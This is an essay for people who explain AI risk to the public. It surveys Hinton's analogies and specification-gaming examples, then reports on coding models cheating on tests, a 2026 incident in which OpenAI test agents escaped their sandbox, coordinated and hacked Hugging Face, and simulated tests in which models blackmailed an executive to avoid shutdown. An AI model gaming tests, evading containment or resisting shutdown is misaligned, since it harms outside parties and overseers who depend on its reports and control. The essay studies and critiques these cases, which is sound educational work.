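Hinton has two favorite images for the difference in ability between people and future AI, and they point to different remedies. Nolan's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* describes an April 2025 interview in which Hinton compared humanity to somebody with a very cute tiger cub. He said you should worry unless you can be very sure it won't want to kill you when it has grown up. CINA Radio's *You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet* (2026) shows that he was still using the image in September 2026.

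The lesson of the cub is to find out what it will be like before it grows, or not to raise it. In the same interview, Hinton urged the public to press governments for regulation. He offered the cub as the best way to understand the situation "emotionally", and it does that well, but it illustrates the problem of control poorly. A grown tiger is dangerous because of its teeth and instincts, not because it outwits its owner. Tigers, like gorillas, depend on humans for their survival as a species. Like Cotra's chimpanzee, a tiger also inherits a wild nature that an AI lacks. Hinton himself explains AI misbehavior differently. In Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he says that a model that tried to blackmail an engineer had learned to do so from text on the internet, and then calls it "a tiger cub that can already blackmail you".

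In August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton proposed the analogy of a mother and baby instead. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, quotes him saying that this is our only example of a smarter being "controlled by a less intelligent thing". He wants developers to give AI "maternal instincts" so that it protects people even when it is far more capable than they are. Zhao (2025) reports his response to the worry that such an AI might rewrite itself. He said that most mothers wouldn't switch off their maternal instinct if they could, because they know their child would suffer. He also expects caring AIs to restrain any that go bad.

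In the tiger cub analogy, people stay safe by remaining in charge, while in the mother analogy they give up power and rely on being loved. "Controlled" overstates a baby's influence, since a mother will take scissors away however loudly the baby objects. Some listeners will find that future humiliating even if it is safe. According to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*, one of Hinton's slides in Toronto in 2026 described humans realizing "their full but rather limited potential".

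Futurism's *Mommy Issues* asks whether a maternal instinct exists. Hinton's proposal doesn't depend on the answer, because fathers and adoptive parents also care for children, and "a good parent" would work equally well. The larger difficulty is that evolution helped shape parents' love, and developers would have to produce something like it through training. The image describes an AI with the right goals but doesn't explain how to make one, and Hinton called it "the best I can do here, so far".

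Geoffrey Hinton's playground example may work better for a listener who dislikes animal comparisons. Fox Business' *'Godfather of AI' warns machines could soon outthink humans* quotes him asking people to imagine being in charge of a playground of three-year-olds and working for them. Any adult can see how easily they could get their way without force or malice, perhaps by promising candy. But most adults are fond of small children, so the explainer still has to say that an AI might not feel that way about people.

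## Clips of AI systems gaming their scores

Listeners have to imagine the gorilla and genie scenarios, whereas a video clip shows them something that happened. AI researchers have collected dozens of recordings of specification gaming, which many of them call reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a measure without doing what its makers intended. The best-known clips date from 2013 to 2020 and show small systems with very limited abilities, so an explainer should present them as history.

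The most famous clip shows a motorboat going in circles. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly, ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the course and none for progress, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

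OpenAI suggested that a little human feedback might have prevented the circling. Six months later, its own test of human feedback, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), produced another famous clip. People watched pairs of short videos of a simulated robot and picked the one that came closer to the goal. A program inferred a reward from their choices and trained the robot on it. This worked well for a backflip, which took about 900 judgments and less than an hour of a person's time. But a robot hand meant to grasp a ball moved between the ball and the camera instead, so that it only appeared to be holding the ball. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture to help the judges see depth.

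The Tetris clip is older. In 2013, a programmer wrote software to play Nintendo games without telling it their rules or aims. It recorded a person playing for a short time, found numbers in the game's memory that tended to go up, and then looked for button presses that would make them go up further. This got Mario through the first two stages of *Super Mario Bros.* In Tetris, placing a piece earns a few points immediately, so the software piled the pieces up badly and never completed a line. Just before the piece that would have ended the game, it pressed pause and never resumed. An explainer would be wrong to say that somebody told the program not to lose.

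Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, published a list of 30 such cases in April 2018, and other people sent in more. The list had grown to about 60 by April 2020, when *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) described the problem for a wider audience. In one case, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it.

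### Why the clips work

A clip takes less than a minute and shows a real system, so it is hard to dismiss as science fiction. It also avoids the question of what a machine can want or understand, because the viewer only has to see a boat going around in circles while its score rises. Clips are also a good answer to people who think no competent engineer would choose a bad goal, since specialists chose the boat's score and the Lego arm's reward.

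Speakers still rely on the boat racing clip. Laidlaw (2025) opened *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, a talk to other researchers, by joking that it would be wrong not to start with "this weird boat racing game".

### Laughter, easy fixes and toys

The clips are funny, which helps people remember and share them. But an audience that laughs at a burning boat may conclude that AI is too stupid to be dangerous.

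*Gluing Pizza, Eating Rocks, and Counting Rs in Strawberry* (Sarkar, 2025) examines similar laughter at screenshots, shared in 2024, of AI systems advising people to glue cheese to pizza or eat one small rock a day. People who asked how many rocks to eat wanted a silly answer to share, and Sarkar argues that one message of the shared joke is "We're safe. We're in control." People can also use such answers as arguments, for example that AI can't take your job because it can't even spell "strawberry". Sarkar wants researchers to stop using these answers as examples of AI failure, because they make the genuine examples beside them look frivolous.

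Sarkar's essay is cultural criticism and doesn't measure how audiences react. The boat example also differs from the rocks example because OpenAI was running an ordinary experiment, not trying to make the agent look silly. But the warning seems to apply to a talk that plays ten funny clips in a row. One or two clips are probably enough, and the explainer should say right away what they show.

The boat's score is the best reply to "it's just stupid". The agent did better than people at what it was trained to do, and the researchers' mistake was their choice of measure. Krakovna and colleagues argue that a good learning algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss, so choosing the right measure can become more important as AI improves. They compare the flipped Lego block with Move 37, which astonished experts when DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played it against Lee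 Sedol in 2016. Both were unexpected ways of meeting a stated objective, but people admired Move 37 because its objective, winning at Go, was what they wanted.

Viewers may also decide that the problem is a bug with an easy fix, and they are often right about the case they saw. Points for finishing the race would probably have kept the boat on course, and adding white lines did fix the problem with the hand. Krakovna has noticed that people who see one example tend to suggest closing that loophole, and she finds that 50 examples make it clearer that this approach won't work in general. A long list does show how easily designers miss something. To specify the Lego task properly, for instance, they also needed to require that the red block be the right way up and directly above the blue one.

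But a list of loopholes that researchers found and closed could equally reassure a skeptic. The explainer should add that somebody had to notice each failure before anyone could fix it. Noticing is easy when a boat is on fire, but harder when the flaw is in a long computer program that appears to work.

Other viewers will point out that these were toy systems. Some of the systems on Krakovna's list exploited bugs in simulated physics that the real world doesn't have. One walking robot, for example, hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Krakovna and colleagues answer that designers make false assumptions about the real world too. The designers of a traffic management system might assume that its software has no security holes, and the system might then find one. This argument is reasonable, but the traffic system is imaginary, so recent coding models are a more convincing answer.

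### What the boat can't show

The boat agent got the high score its makers had asked for, so it illustrates only outer misalignment. A listener who has seen only this example could reasonably conclude that a better scoring rule would solve the whole problem.

The CoinRun agent that ran past its coin fills this gap, but showing what went wrong takes two short clips, one from training and one with the coin moved. The second clip alone might look like clumsiness. With both, viewers can see that the agent gets past the enemies as skillfully as it did in training. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that a system's capabilities carry over to a new situation but its goal doesn't carry over as intended.

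### Coding models that pass the test without solving the problem

Programmers check their code with tests, which are small programs that run the code and compare its output with the right answer. Developers also use tests to train coding models, by rewarding code that passes. Passing is a proxy for working code, just as points were a proxy for racing well.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gives an example nearly as simple as the boat. It asks a model to write a function that recognizes prime numbers, with a test altered to require the wrong answer for 7. A correct function fails the test, but a model can pass by adding a line that makes an exception for 7. Anyone who remembers what prime numbers are can see what is wrong with that.

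They altered the tests for many programming tasks in this way and told the models to follow the written description if it conflicted with a test, so a model could pass only by cheating. On tasks taken from real software projects, the cheating rate was 76 percent for GPT-5, 70 percent for Claude Sonnet 3.7, and 48 percent for the newer Claude Sonnet 4. On simpler, self-contained problems, GPT-5 cheated only 2.9 percent of the time.

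Unlike the boat agent, these language models can often describe what a user wants. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organization that tests what AI models can do, points out that the boat agent had no general knowledge of boats or races, so it could not have known that it was gaming anything. When METR asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program for a calculation, o3 wrote one that looked up the answer the scoring software had already worked out and returned it. METR then asked whether this matched the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, it reliably said that its shortcuts were what the user intended. METR also offered people money for high scores on its tasks, and knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way.

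This behavior is harder to classify as outer or inner misalignment. METR notes that a model receives no reward for its score on these tests, so the behavior is probably a habit from training. If the training tests had loopholes, the reward was faulty, as it was for the boat. But the models have also done this on tasks whose instructions forbid it.

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) found that nearly every coding model tested searched for an existing solution instead of working one out, mostly on the hardest problems, even though Gui had removed the solutions beforehand. Gui thinks the models picked up this "learned shortcut" in training environments that leaked the answers, and calls it "not a sign of intelligence". The study didn't examine the training, so this explanation remains a hypothesis, but it is useful for a lay audience because it doesn't assume that the models were scheming.

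Rates of cheating in 2026 depended heavily on the test. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 never exploited a loophole, and the worst model did so 13.9 percent of the time. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and found cheating rates from 20.8 percent, for Kimi K2.5, to 76.1 percent, for Claude Opus 4.6. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), models called Opus and Sonnet reached their answers without doing the work in about one run in eight, and GPT-Sol did so in half. An explainer shouldn't present any one of these figures as how often AI cheats. It is safer to say that many leading models cheat on some tasks, at widely varying rates.

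The rate can also change with what a model has just read. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems that each included one faulty test, and forbade them to cheat on it. Only 7 percent of agents working alone cheated. In teams whose instructions mentioned that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Once a teammate's cheat appeared in the shared record as accepted, 94 percent of the agents who saw it cheated too. By contrast, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

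Cheating also makes it hard to tell how capable a model is. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of the software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measuring length by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR didn't regard either figure as reliable. It had detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

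Clearer instructions sometimes greatly reduce cheating. Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's cheating from 92 percent to 1 percent on one set of problems by telling it to stop and explain if a test was flawed. They also gave models a way to hand an impossible task back to a person, which cut GPT-5's rate on a harder set from 54 percent to 9 percent but made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1. But a prompt about valid methods lowered the rate in *BAITBENCH* by only about 6 percentage points, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs of one task after METR told it not to.

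A viewer who wanted to fix the boat may suggest penalizing a model whenever it cheats. METR warns that this could teach the model to cheat in ways that the monitoring system can't detect. If the obvious cases disappeared, developers would have to look more carefully to find out whether the cheating had stopped. METR suggests repairing the flawed test each time a monitor catches a cheat, instead of punishing the model. OpenAI did roughly this in 2017 when it drew white lines for the people judging the robot hand.

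## Using incidents and tests from current AI systems

A coding model that cheats on a test does no damage outside the test, so a listener may find the cheating as trivial as the burning boat. But in July 2026, AI agents cheating on a test broke into another company's computers. Within weeks, a firm that tests political messages had tried the story on an audience.

### The dial tests of July and August 2026

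Engagious ran focus groups about AI risk with conservative and liberal men and women on July 28 and 29 and August 13 and 20. In a dial test, people turn a dial while they listen to a script to show their reaction to each part. The script used here began with familiar worries such as lost jobs, moved on to catastrophic risks and ended with proposals for regulation.

According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the middle part of the script didn't work in the first round. It told people to worry because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Engagious doesn't explain the difference, though such warnings have a weakness with any audience. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* observes that critics hear hypocrisy or "fear-based marketing"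 when companies warn of disaster while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development.

For the second round, Engagious replaced the three men's warnings with a simple account of how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked others and deceived people. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect", and risks that had sounded like scaremongering to participants in July now seemed plausible.

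The account reminded participants of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Maximum Overdrive*, *Mission: Impossible*, *I, Robot*, *Terminator* and some *Star Trek* episodes. The new script had mentioned "science fiction" and "Hollywood", which Engagious thinks may have prompted these comparisons. Journalists had made the same connection. Newport's *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?* quotes an Associated Press line that James Cameron, who directed *The Terminator*, "did warn us".

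The films don't seem to have led these groups to dismiss the risk, but they could easily lead people to misread the agents' motives. In *The Terminator*, machines set out to kill people, whereas the OpenAI agents were trying to pass a test. Alarming material may also encourage people to describe AI in human terms. In the experiment by Hou and colleagues, people who had read the articles about severe risks later used more human-like language to describe a chatbot. It is therefore worth explaining early what the agents were trying to do, before listeners assume a motive they know from a film.

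The results are encouraging, but they are weak evidence. Engagious gives no participant numbers or dial scores, and it used no control group. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, such as replacing the complaint that AI makes people dumber with the complaint that AI is dehumanizing, which scored much better. The firm was looking for a message that would win support for AI regulation, and it doesn't name a client. Engagious' *Swing Voter Project* describes the firm's business as refining "business and issue-advocacy messaging".

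The groups also compared a real incident with famous people's warnings. Nobody heard an invented story, such as the ones about paperclips or King Midas, so the results can't show that real cases explain misalignment better. Engagious measured persuasion rather than understanding, and a participant could have left both horrified and convinced that the AI had a grudge against its victim. Support for regulation doesn't show understanding either, because in the first round people supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

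### What happened at Hugging Face

The victim was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. In each task, an agent had to attack a particular program in a particular way and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI had left off some of the safeguards it uses with customers to measure the most the models could do. It intended each agent to work alone and without open access to the internet.

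OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents got around both restrictions. They left messages for one another on an improvised message board, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers, where they obtained login credentials and a limited amount of private data. Ajeya Cotra, an outside investigator who had made the comparison with a pet chimpanzee, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that about 1,200 agents communicated through the message board and 700 of them worked together on the attack.

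Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's security staff noticed unusual activity on July 19, and the company admitted its part two days later.

Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the scoring program so that they could fool it. The investigators found that the agents had already discovered how to get the hidden data for any task. But after reading a paper about the test, the agents expected the scorer to check how they had found the data as well. OpenAI's version didn't check the method, so the attack did nothing for their scores. Before this was established, OpenAI (2026) wrote in its July 21 announcement that the agents had been looking for the answers to the test, and Cotra believed this too when she began her work.

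OpenAI attributes the behavior partly to tasks that seemed impossible. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI also found that one of the training runs behind the main model had reinforced a habit of probing for hidden files and evaluation code.

### Which claim the incident supports

The incident is most useful for the claim that a system can understand what people want without acting on it. During the attack, one agent wrote in its reasoning that the action was "arguably unauthorized" and potentially outside the scope of its task, then continued anyway. Another hesitated until a different agent posted "GO" on the message board. But some agents refused. One called the activity "clearly unethical" and left, and others took steps to stop the transfer of private data. An explainer should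 include these refusals because they show that training had instilled some of what OpenAI intended.

The incident also gives some support to instrumental convergence. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. But the incident is a poor example of resistance to shutdown. Cotra describes agents volunteering for experiments that could ruin their own chances on the test, and several of their runs ended early. A listener who has *The Terminator* in mind will not expect that. This behavior fits better with Bostrom's remark that a program with many copies may have little reason to protect any one of them.

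The incident needs careful wording when used as an example of losing control, because agents did things nobody had approved for days, but people then found out and stopped them. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot". Cotra goes further and judges it more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. That is an investigator's estimate of how fast things are moving, which the incident itself can't confirm.

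### "People left the door open"

Many critics blame OpenAI and object to the phrase "rogue AI". In Reboot Democracy's *The Halitosis of Our Times*, Anirudh Dinesh calls the incident a sequence of poor human decisions. OpenAI turned off safeguards, and somebody had accidentally exposed Hugging Face login details on the public internet. A researcher told Scientific American that the test did not seem to have been well isolated or monitored. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argues in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that attributing intent to the models lets the company escape responsibility.

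OpenAI's own findings support much of this criticism. The company admits that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. It also found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could make such behavior more than 100 times rarer in the same kind of test. But missing safeguards explain only why nobody stopped the agents, not why agents with a software puzzle to solve attacked an outside company.

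A related objection is that the AI only did what it was told. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* grants that this is true in a sense, since OpenAI asked for a solution and presumably didn't tell the model not to hack other companies to get one. But it argues that the objection misses the point, because a human contractor wouldn't need that instruction, and the agents' own notes suggest that at least some of them didn't need it either.

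### "It's an advertisement"

Some people suspected a marketing stunt, because the story makes OpenAI's models look formidable. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls this ridiculous, given that OpenAI lost control of its models, they hacked one of its partners, the company didn't notice for several days, and law enforcement got involved. An expert told Live Science in *No, OpenAI's model didn't go rogue when it hacked into Hugging Face* that AI companies have every incentive to show that their models are powerful and that they take the risks seriously. The expert saw this as a reason to separate the technical evidence from the marketing, but not as proof that the findings are untrue.

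An explainer can do this by relying on people outside OpenAI. Hugging Face reported the break-in first, and the research organizations METR and Redwood Research later published a 91-page analysis. The analysis wasn't fully independent, because OpenAI requested it and asked the investigators to look only at July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Cotra acknowledges that the investigators can't rule out successful tampering with the logs after that.

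Dinesh also objects that OpenAI printed the agents' notes beside translations into fluent first-person English. One note ended "Could be risky. Yet goal solution." The translation turned this into a reflection on whether the action could help the agent achieve "my goal". The translation is easier to read, but it makes the agent sound more like a person than the original does. It is better to describe what the agents did and, if a quotation is necessary, to use the original.

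A short version for a lay audience might be:

> In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI could find weaknesses in software. Hundreds of AI agents got onto the internet, which they weren't supposed to do, and broke into another company's computers, mostly to find out how to fool the program marking them. Nobody had told them to. Some wrote that it probably wasn't allowed and did it anyway, while others refused. OpenAI had left off some of its usual safeguards and took days to notice.

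Someone with very little time to explain can use the example of the model that broke into a crypto wallet to finish a software update, which illustrates a similar point and involves only one agent.

### The simulated blackmail

One of the most popular stories from an AI laboratory in 2025 took place only in a simulation. In its best-known scenario, a model handles email for a fictional company. It reads emails showing that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair, and in some runs it threatens to reveal the affair.

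Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers, including its own, in scenarios of this kind. The models normally refuse harmful requests, but they sometimes chose blackmail or helped with corporate espionage when they had no ethical way to reach their goals. The researchers thought the consistency across companies pointed to a fundamental risk rather than one developer's mistake.

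Unlike the Hugging Face incident, the story supports the claim that a system may have a reason to avoid shutdown. It is also easy to follow, but listeners raise some good objections.

Anthropic agrees that it staged the scene and emphasizes that it set up the tests to force a choice. A car crash test is informative, though nobody would use it to estimate how many cars crash each year. Similarly, the blackmail test shows that the models could behave like this under pressure, not how often they would do so in an office. An explainer who says "AI blackmails people to stay alive" leaves out the most important fact about the test, which is that it was staged to force a choice.

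A skeptic may also suspect that the model was playing a role. Language models learn from a great deal of fiction, and an email account that contains both a plan to shut the model down and a guilty secret resembles the opening of a thriller, where a reader would expect blackmail next. This may well be part of the explanation. If so, the results are weaker evidence of how models behave in ordinary work, where nobody has planted such clues. But a model with access to a real email account could do real harm while playing a role, so the objection mainly concerns the cause of the behavior, not its importance. The possibility of role-playing is also a reason not to present the story as proof that the model feared death.

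The suspicion that Anthropic gains from dramatic results has some basis, because the company profits from a reputation for both powerful models and candor. That is a reason to want other laboratories to repeat the test, but it doesn't show that the results are wrong. Anthropic's own models were also among those that misbehaved.

People who retell the story have incentives too. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes how Drew Spartz's YouTube video about the experiment attracted few viewers at first. He then found a detail in Anthropic's paper that let him replace "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, and the video reached 10 million views. Someone whose audience has seen that title will probably have to start by explaining that nobody died. Spartz has since shifted from industry news toward fictional stories about AI takeovers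 because he thinks stories reach a more primitive emotion.

### Crows that collect the wrong thing

Real cases don't have to involve AI. In *Alternative Thought Experiments for AI Safety*, McDonald suggests preparing listeners for the paperclip maximizer with the story of six rooks, birds of the crow family, at Puy du Fou, a theme park in France. Staff taught the rooks to pick up litter and drop it in a box that released a treat each time. This mostly worked, but the birds sometimes dropped in pieces of wood instead.

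McDonald worries that newcomers assume a superintelligent machine must understand morality, and so conclude that it has turned evil when it destroys the world. Nobody expects a crow to share human values, so the responsibility falls on the people who designed the reward. They used treats as a proxy for a clean park, and a bird could earn one without cleaning anything.

According to the original report, as McDonald quotes it, the birds "would try to trick" their trainer, whereas McDonald explains the wood by saying that a crow doesn't know what counts as trash. Either way, the box rewarded them for wood. The bigger limitation is that a better box would fix the problem, so the example supports only the claim that a stated goal can leave out what matters. To argue from the crows to a catastrophe, McDonald adds the claim that intelligence and moral sense are uncorrelated, which is stronger than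 Bostrom's version of the orthogonality thesis. The example is a good answer to "it must have turned evil", but it doesn't address much more capable systems.

### The child who inherits a company

Cotra's best-known story for lay readers is invented. In it, you are eight years old, your parents have left you a $1 trillion company, and you have to hire someone to run it without help from any adult you can trust. Some applicants are Saints, who would look after your interests. Others are Sycophants, who would do whatever wins your approval in the short term, or Schemers, who have their own plans and will say anything to get the job. You can test all the applicants, but tests designed by an eight-year-old are easy to pass.

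The child stands for people training a superintelligent AI, and the hiring stands for training, which favors models that perform well but doesn't reveal why they do. The story suits someone who says that engineers would test a dangerous AI first. The Hugging Face agents are a real counterpart to the dishonest applicant. In about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators examined, an agent pretended to run one command while running another, apparently as a small test of ways to fool the scorer.

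The comparison is unfair to developers in two respects. Job applicants arrive with their characters already formed, whereas training shapes the model. Developers can also share findings and build better tests, while the child has nobody to help. The Schemer may also distract listeners by giving them a villain. The Sycophant is the better character to focus on because it does harm without a secret plan.

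Noah Wilson, who was working on public outreach about AI risk, tested a shortened version of this story that took about three minutes to read. Afterward, 52 percent of readers said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56 percent said they were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation.

About 25 people read the story, so these figures represent 13 and 14 of them. Even for a random sample, 13 out of 25 would be compatible with a true figure anywhere from about a third to 70 percent, and this sample wasn't random. Wilson recruited 80 of his 100 participants through Prolific, and the other 20 were friends and family. He asked people to judge how much their own views had changed, immediately after they read a text plainly meant to change them. He had no control group that read something else. He also didn't check whether anyone could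 explain what the child and the applicants stood for, or whether the concern lasted until the next day.

The other participants read one of three texts. One reported experts' warnings, another told an invented story about people gradually losing control to AI, and the third explained literal goals and instrumental convergence using King Midas, the paused Tetris game and the boat race. On Wilson's scale for increased concern, the invented story had the highest average (1.88) and the text on literal goals and instrumental convergence had the lowest (1.24). The differences among the four texts could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.18), and they don't support the idea that real cases always persuade people more than invented ones. Neither Wilson nor Engagious tested which kind people understand better.

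### A checklist for real cases

Before using an incident or a laboratory test, an explainer should be able to answer five questions.

1. **What happened?** Describe the actions in two or three plain sentences, without "rogue", "escaped" or "schemed". If the story loses its point without those words, choose another one.
2. **Who says so?** Find the most direct account and at least one from somebody with different interests. For Hugging Face, that means the victim and the outside investigators as well as OpenAI. For a test, read what the researchers say about its limits, which the headline has probably left out.
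3. **What did people arrange?** Say whether the setting was real, which safeguards were off and what the instructions asked for. It is much better for a listener to learn this from the explainer than from a skeptic afterward.
4. **Which claim does it support?** Choose one. The blackmail test is about avoiding shutdown, the crows are about a badly chosen reward, and the Hugging Face agents are mainly about knowing that something is not allowed and doing it anyway.
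5. **When will it date?** Check for corrections on the day of the talk. The first explanation of what the Hugging Face agents were after lasted about five weeks, and by September OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* was describing as misalignment what the company had first treated mainly as a security problem. Give the month and the model's name, use the past tense, and keep a replacement ready. There is no shortage, since METR had already documented 44 incidents of agents defying users, breaking out of tests or faking results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

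## Talking about what an AI "wants" and answering "it's just a program"

A listener who has heard how OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers may answer, "But it's just a program." This is true, so an explainer should ask what the listener thinks follows from it rather than dispute it. Some people mean that a program has no feelings. Others mean that it does only what someone told it to do, or that saying it "wants" something explains nothing.

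### "It has no feelings"

An explainer can grant this at once, because none of the claims about misalignment depends on feelings. Psychologists who study how people judge other minds distinguish agency, such as planning and self-control, from experience, such as pain and pleasure. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) points out that crediting a system with agency doesn't automatically imply that it experiences anything. A chess program, for example, can beat its opponent without taking any pleasure in winning.

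After conceding the point, the explainer has to stick to it. "Aims" and "tries" are safer words than "afraid", "greedy" and "desperate", which describe experience and will bring the objection back if even one of them appears in a story about shutdown.

### "It only does what it was told"

This idea is older than electronic computers. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the letter as an early warning against hype.

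Lovelace's description fits tax software well, but not a trained model, whose behavior depends on billions of numbers that no programmer chose. The listener is right that the computer carries out its arithmetic exactly as instructed, but nobody told the game-playing system to run past the coin.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who is often skeptical of claims about AI, said in a public discussion that even the OpenAI engineers who made ChatGPT don't fully understand why it behaves as it does (Narayanan and Mitchell, in *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*). Bender, a linguist, distrusts such remarks from people promoting language models, because an air of mystery can make weak evidence of "reasoning" sound impressive. Her warning is fair for claims about ability, but it doesn't affect the coin example, which shows only that a system can do something its makers never asked for.

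A listener who says "it only does what it was told" may be worried that the company will escape blame. The explainer can agree that people chose the training data and the reward, and decided when to release the system. Those people are responsible for the result even though they didn't write the system line by line.

### "Saying that it wants something explains nothing"

People reasonably disagree about whether an AI "wants" anything, and the skeptic's best example is a thermostat. Anyone who knows how a thermostat works learns nothing from being told that it closes a switch because it wants the room to be at 65 degrees and thinks the room is colder than that.

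The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) describes three ways for an opponent to predict a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, you would trace the electricity through its circuits, which is possible in principle but hopelessly slow. From the design stance, you would follow the program's instructions, but even in 1971 the best chess programs had become too complex for their designers to do this. From the intentional stance, you assume that the machine has certain goals and information, and you work out the best move for it.

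Suppose you are playing chess against a program and leave your queen where its bishop can safely take it. You can predict that the program will take the queen without reading its code, and the prediction is equally good whether or not the program feels anything. Dennett thought it was a mistake to worry about whether the computer really has desires, because he claimed only that describing it as having them helps people predict what it will do. He wrote that anyone may decline to describe it this way and "accept its checkmates".

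Dennett also explained when such predictions fail. The program may have a weakness that makes it miss the best move, or you may be wrong about what information it has. Sometimes no single move is best. The intentional stance doesn't help predict a breakdown, so a repairman needs the physical stance. People can switch between stances to suit the task.

Chess makes the method look easier than it is, because everybody knows what a chess program is supposed to achieve. With a trained model, the goal is often what we are unsure about. Someone who predicted the game-playing system's moves by assuming that it wanted the coin would have been right throughout training and often wrong once the coin moved. Assuming that it wanted to reach the right-hand end would have predicted its behavior better. The two assumptions led to different predictions that an experiment could test, so at least one of them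 was informative about the system.

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett offers a way to distinguish the chess computer from the thermostat. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, he considers an animal that seeks food in many different ways, each triggered by different things it senses. A purely physical account is unlikely to show what these actions have in common. Saying that the animal wants food does show this, and it lets us make predictions we otherwise couldn't.

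Some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident meet this test. They posted messages, collected passwords and searched for details of the scoring program. Saying that the agents were trying to get a passing mark connects these seemingly unrelated actions. It also suggests that they would have looked for another route if one had been closed. By contrast, when a chatbot names the capital of France, saying "it wants to tell you about Paris" adds nothing to our understanding of the chatbot.

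A skeptic can still reply that a good prediction isn't a full explanation, since it doesn't include what inside the system produced the behavior. The skeptic is right, and an explainer who wants to give the cause has to talk about training.

### Why critics distrust such words

*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) revived a complaint that the computer scientist Drew McDermott made in 1976. Researchers were labeling parts of their programs "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL", and McDermott called these labels "wishful mnemonics" because they assumed what the researchers still had to show. He suggested that they rename such a part "G0034" and see whether they could convince anyone that G0034 understood something.

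One of Mitchell's modern examples is a remark by Demis Hassabis of DeepMind that "AlphaGo's goal is to beat the best human players". She accepts that DeepMind's scientists know the program has no goals in the human sense, but thinks such shorthand misleads the public and can influence how experts think too. The remark predicts AlphaGo's moves on the board, but it could lead someone to conclude wrongly that AlphaGo might also try to distract its opponent, as a person determined to win might. An explainer who says a system has a goal should therefore also say what kinds of action it can take.

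Murray Shanahan, a professor at Imperial College London, is more tolerant of everyday shorthand. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022), he calls it harmless to say that your phone "thinks" you are in the car park, because nobody takes such phrases seriously enough to ask, say, a watch to get the time right in future. But language models sound so much like people that listeners may take the same shorthand literally, so he recommends regularly recalling how the systems work.

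Shanahan explains in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024) that his concern is when a word like "belief" is appropriate. He says readers were wrong to take him to mean that a language model is *just* a next-word predictor and so can't have beliefs. A chatbot that only exchanges text can't look in a pot to check whether it has water. A system that can look, act and change its answer after finding something out comes closer to the situations in which people normally talk about beliefs. Many current AI agents search files, run code and respond to the results, so his warning applies less strongly to them than to the chatbots of 2022.

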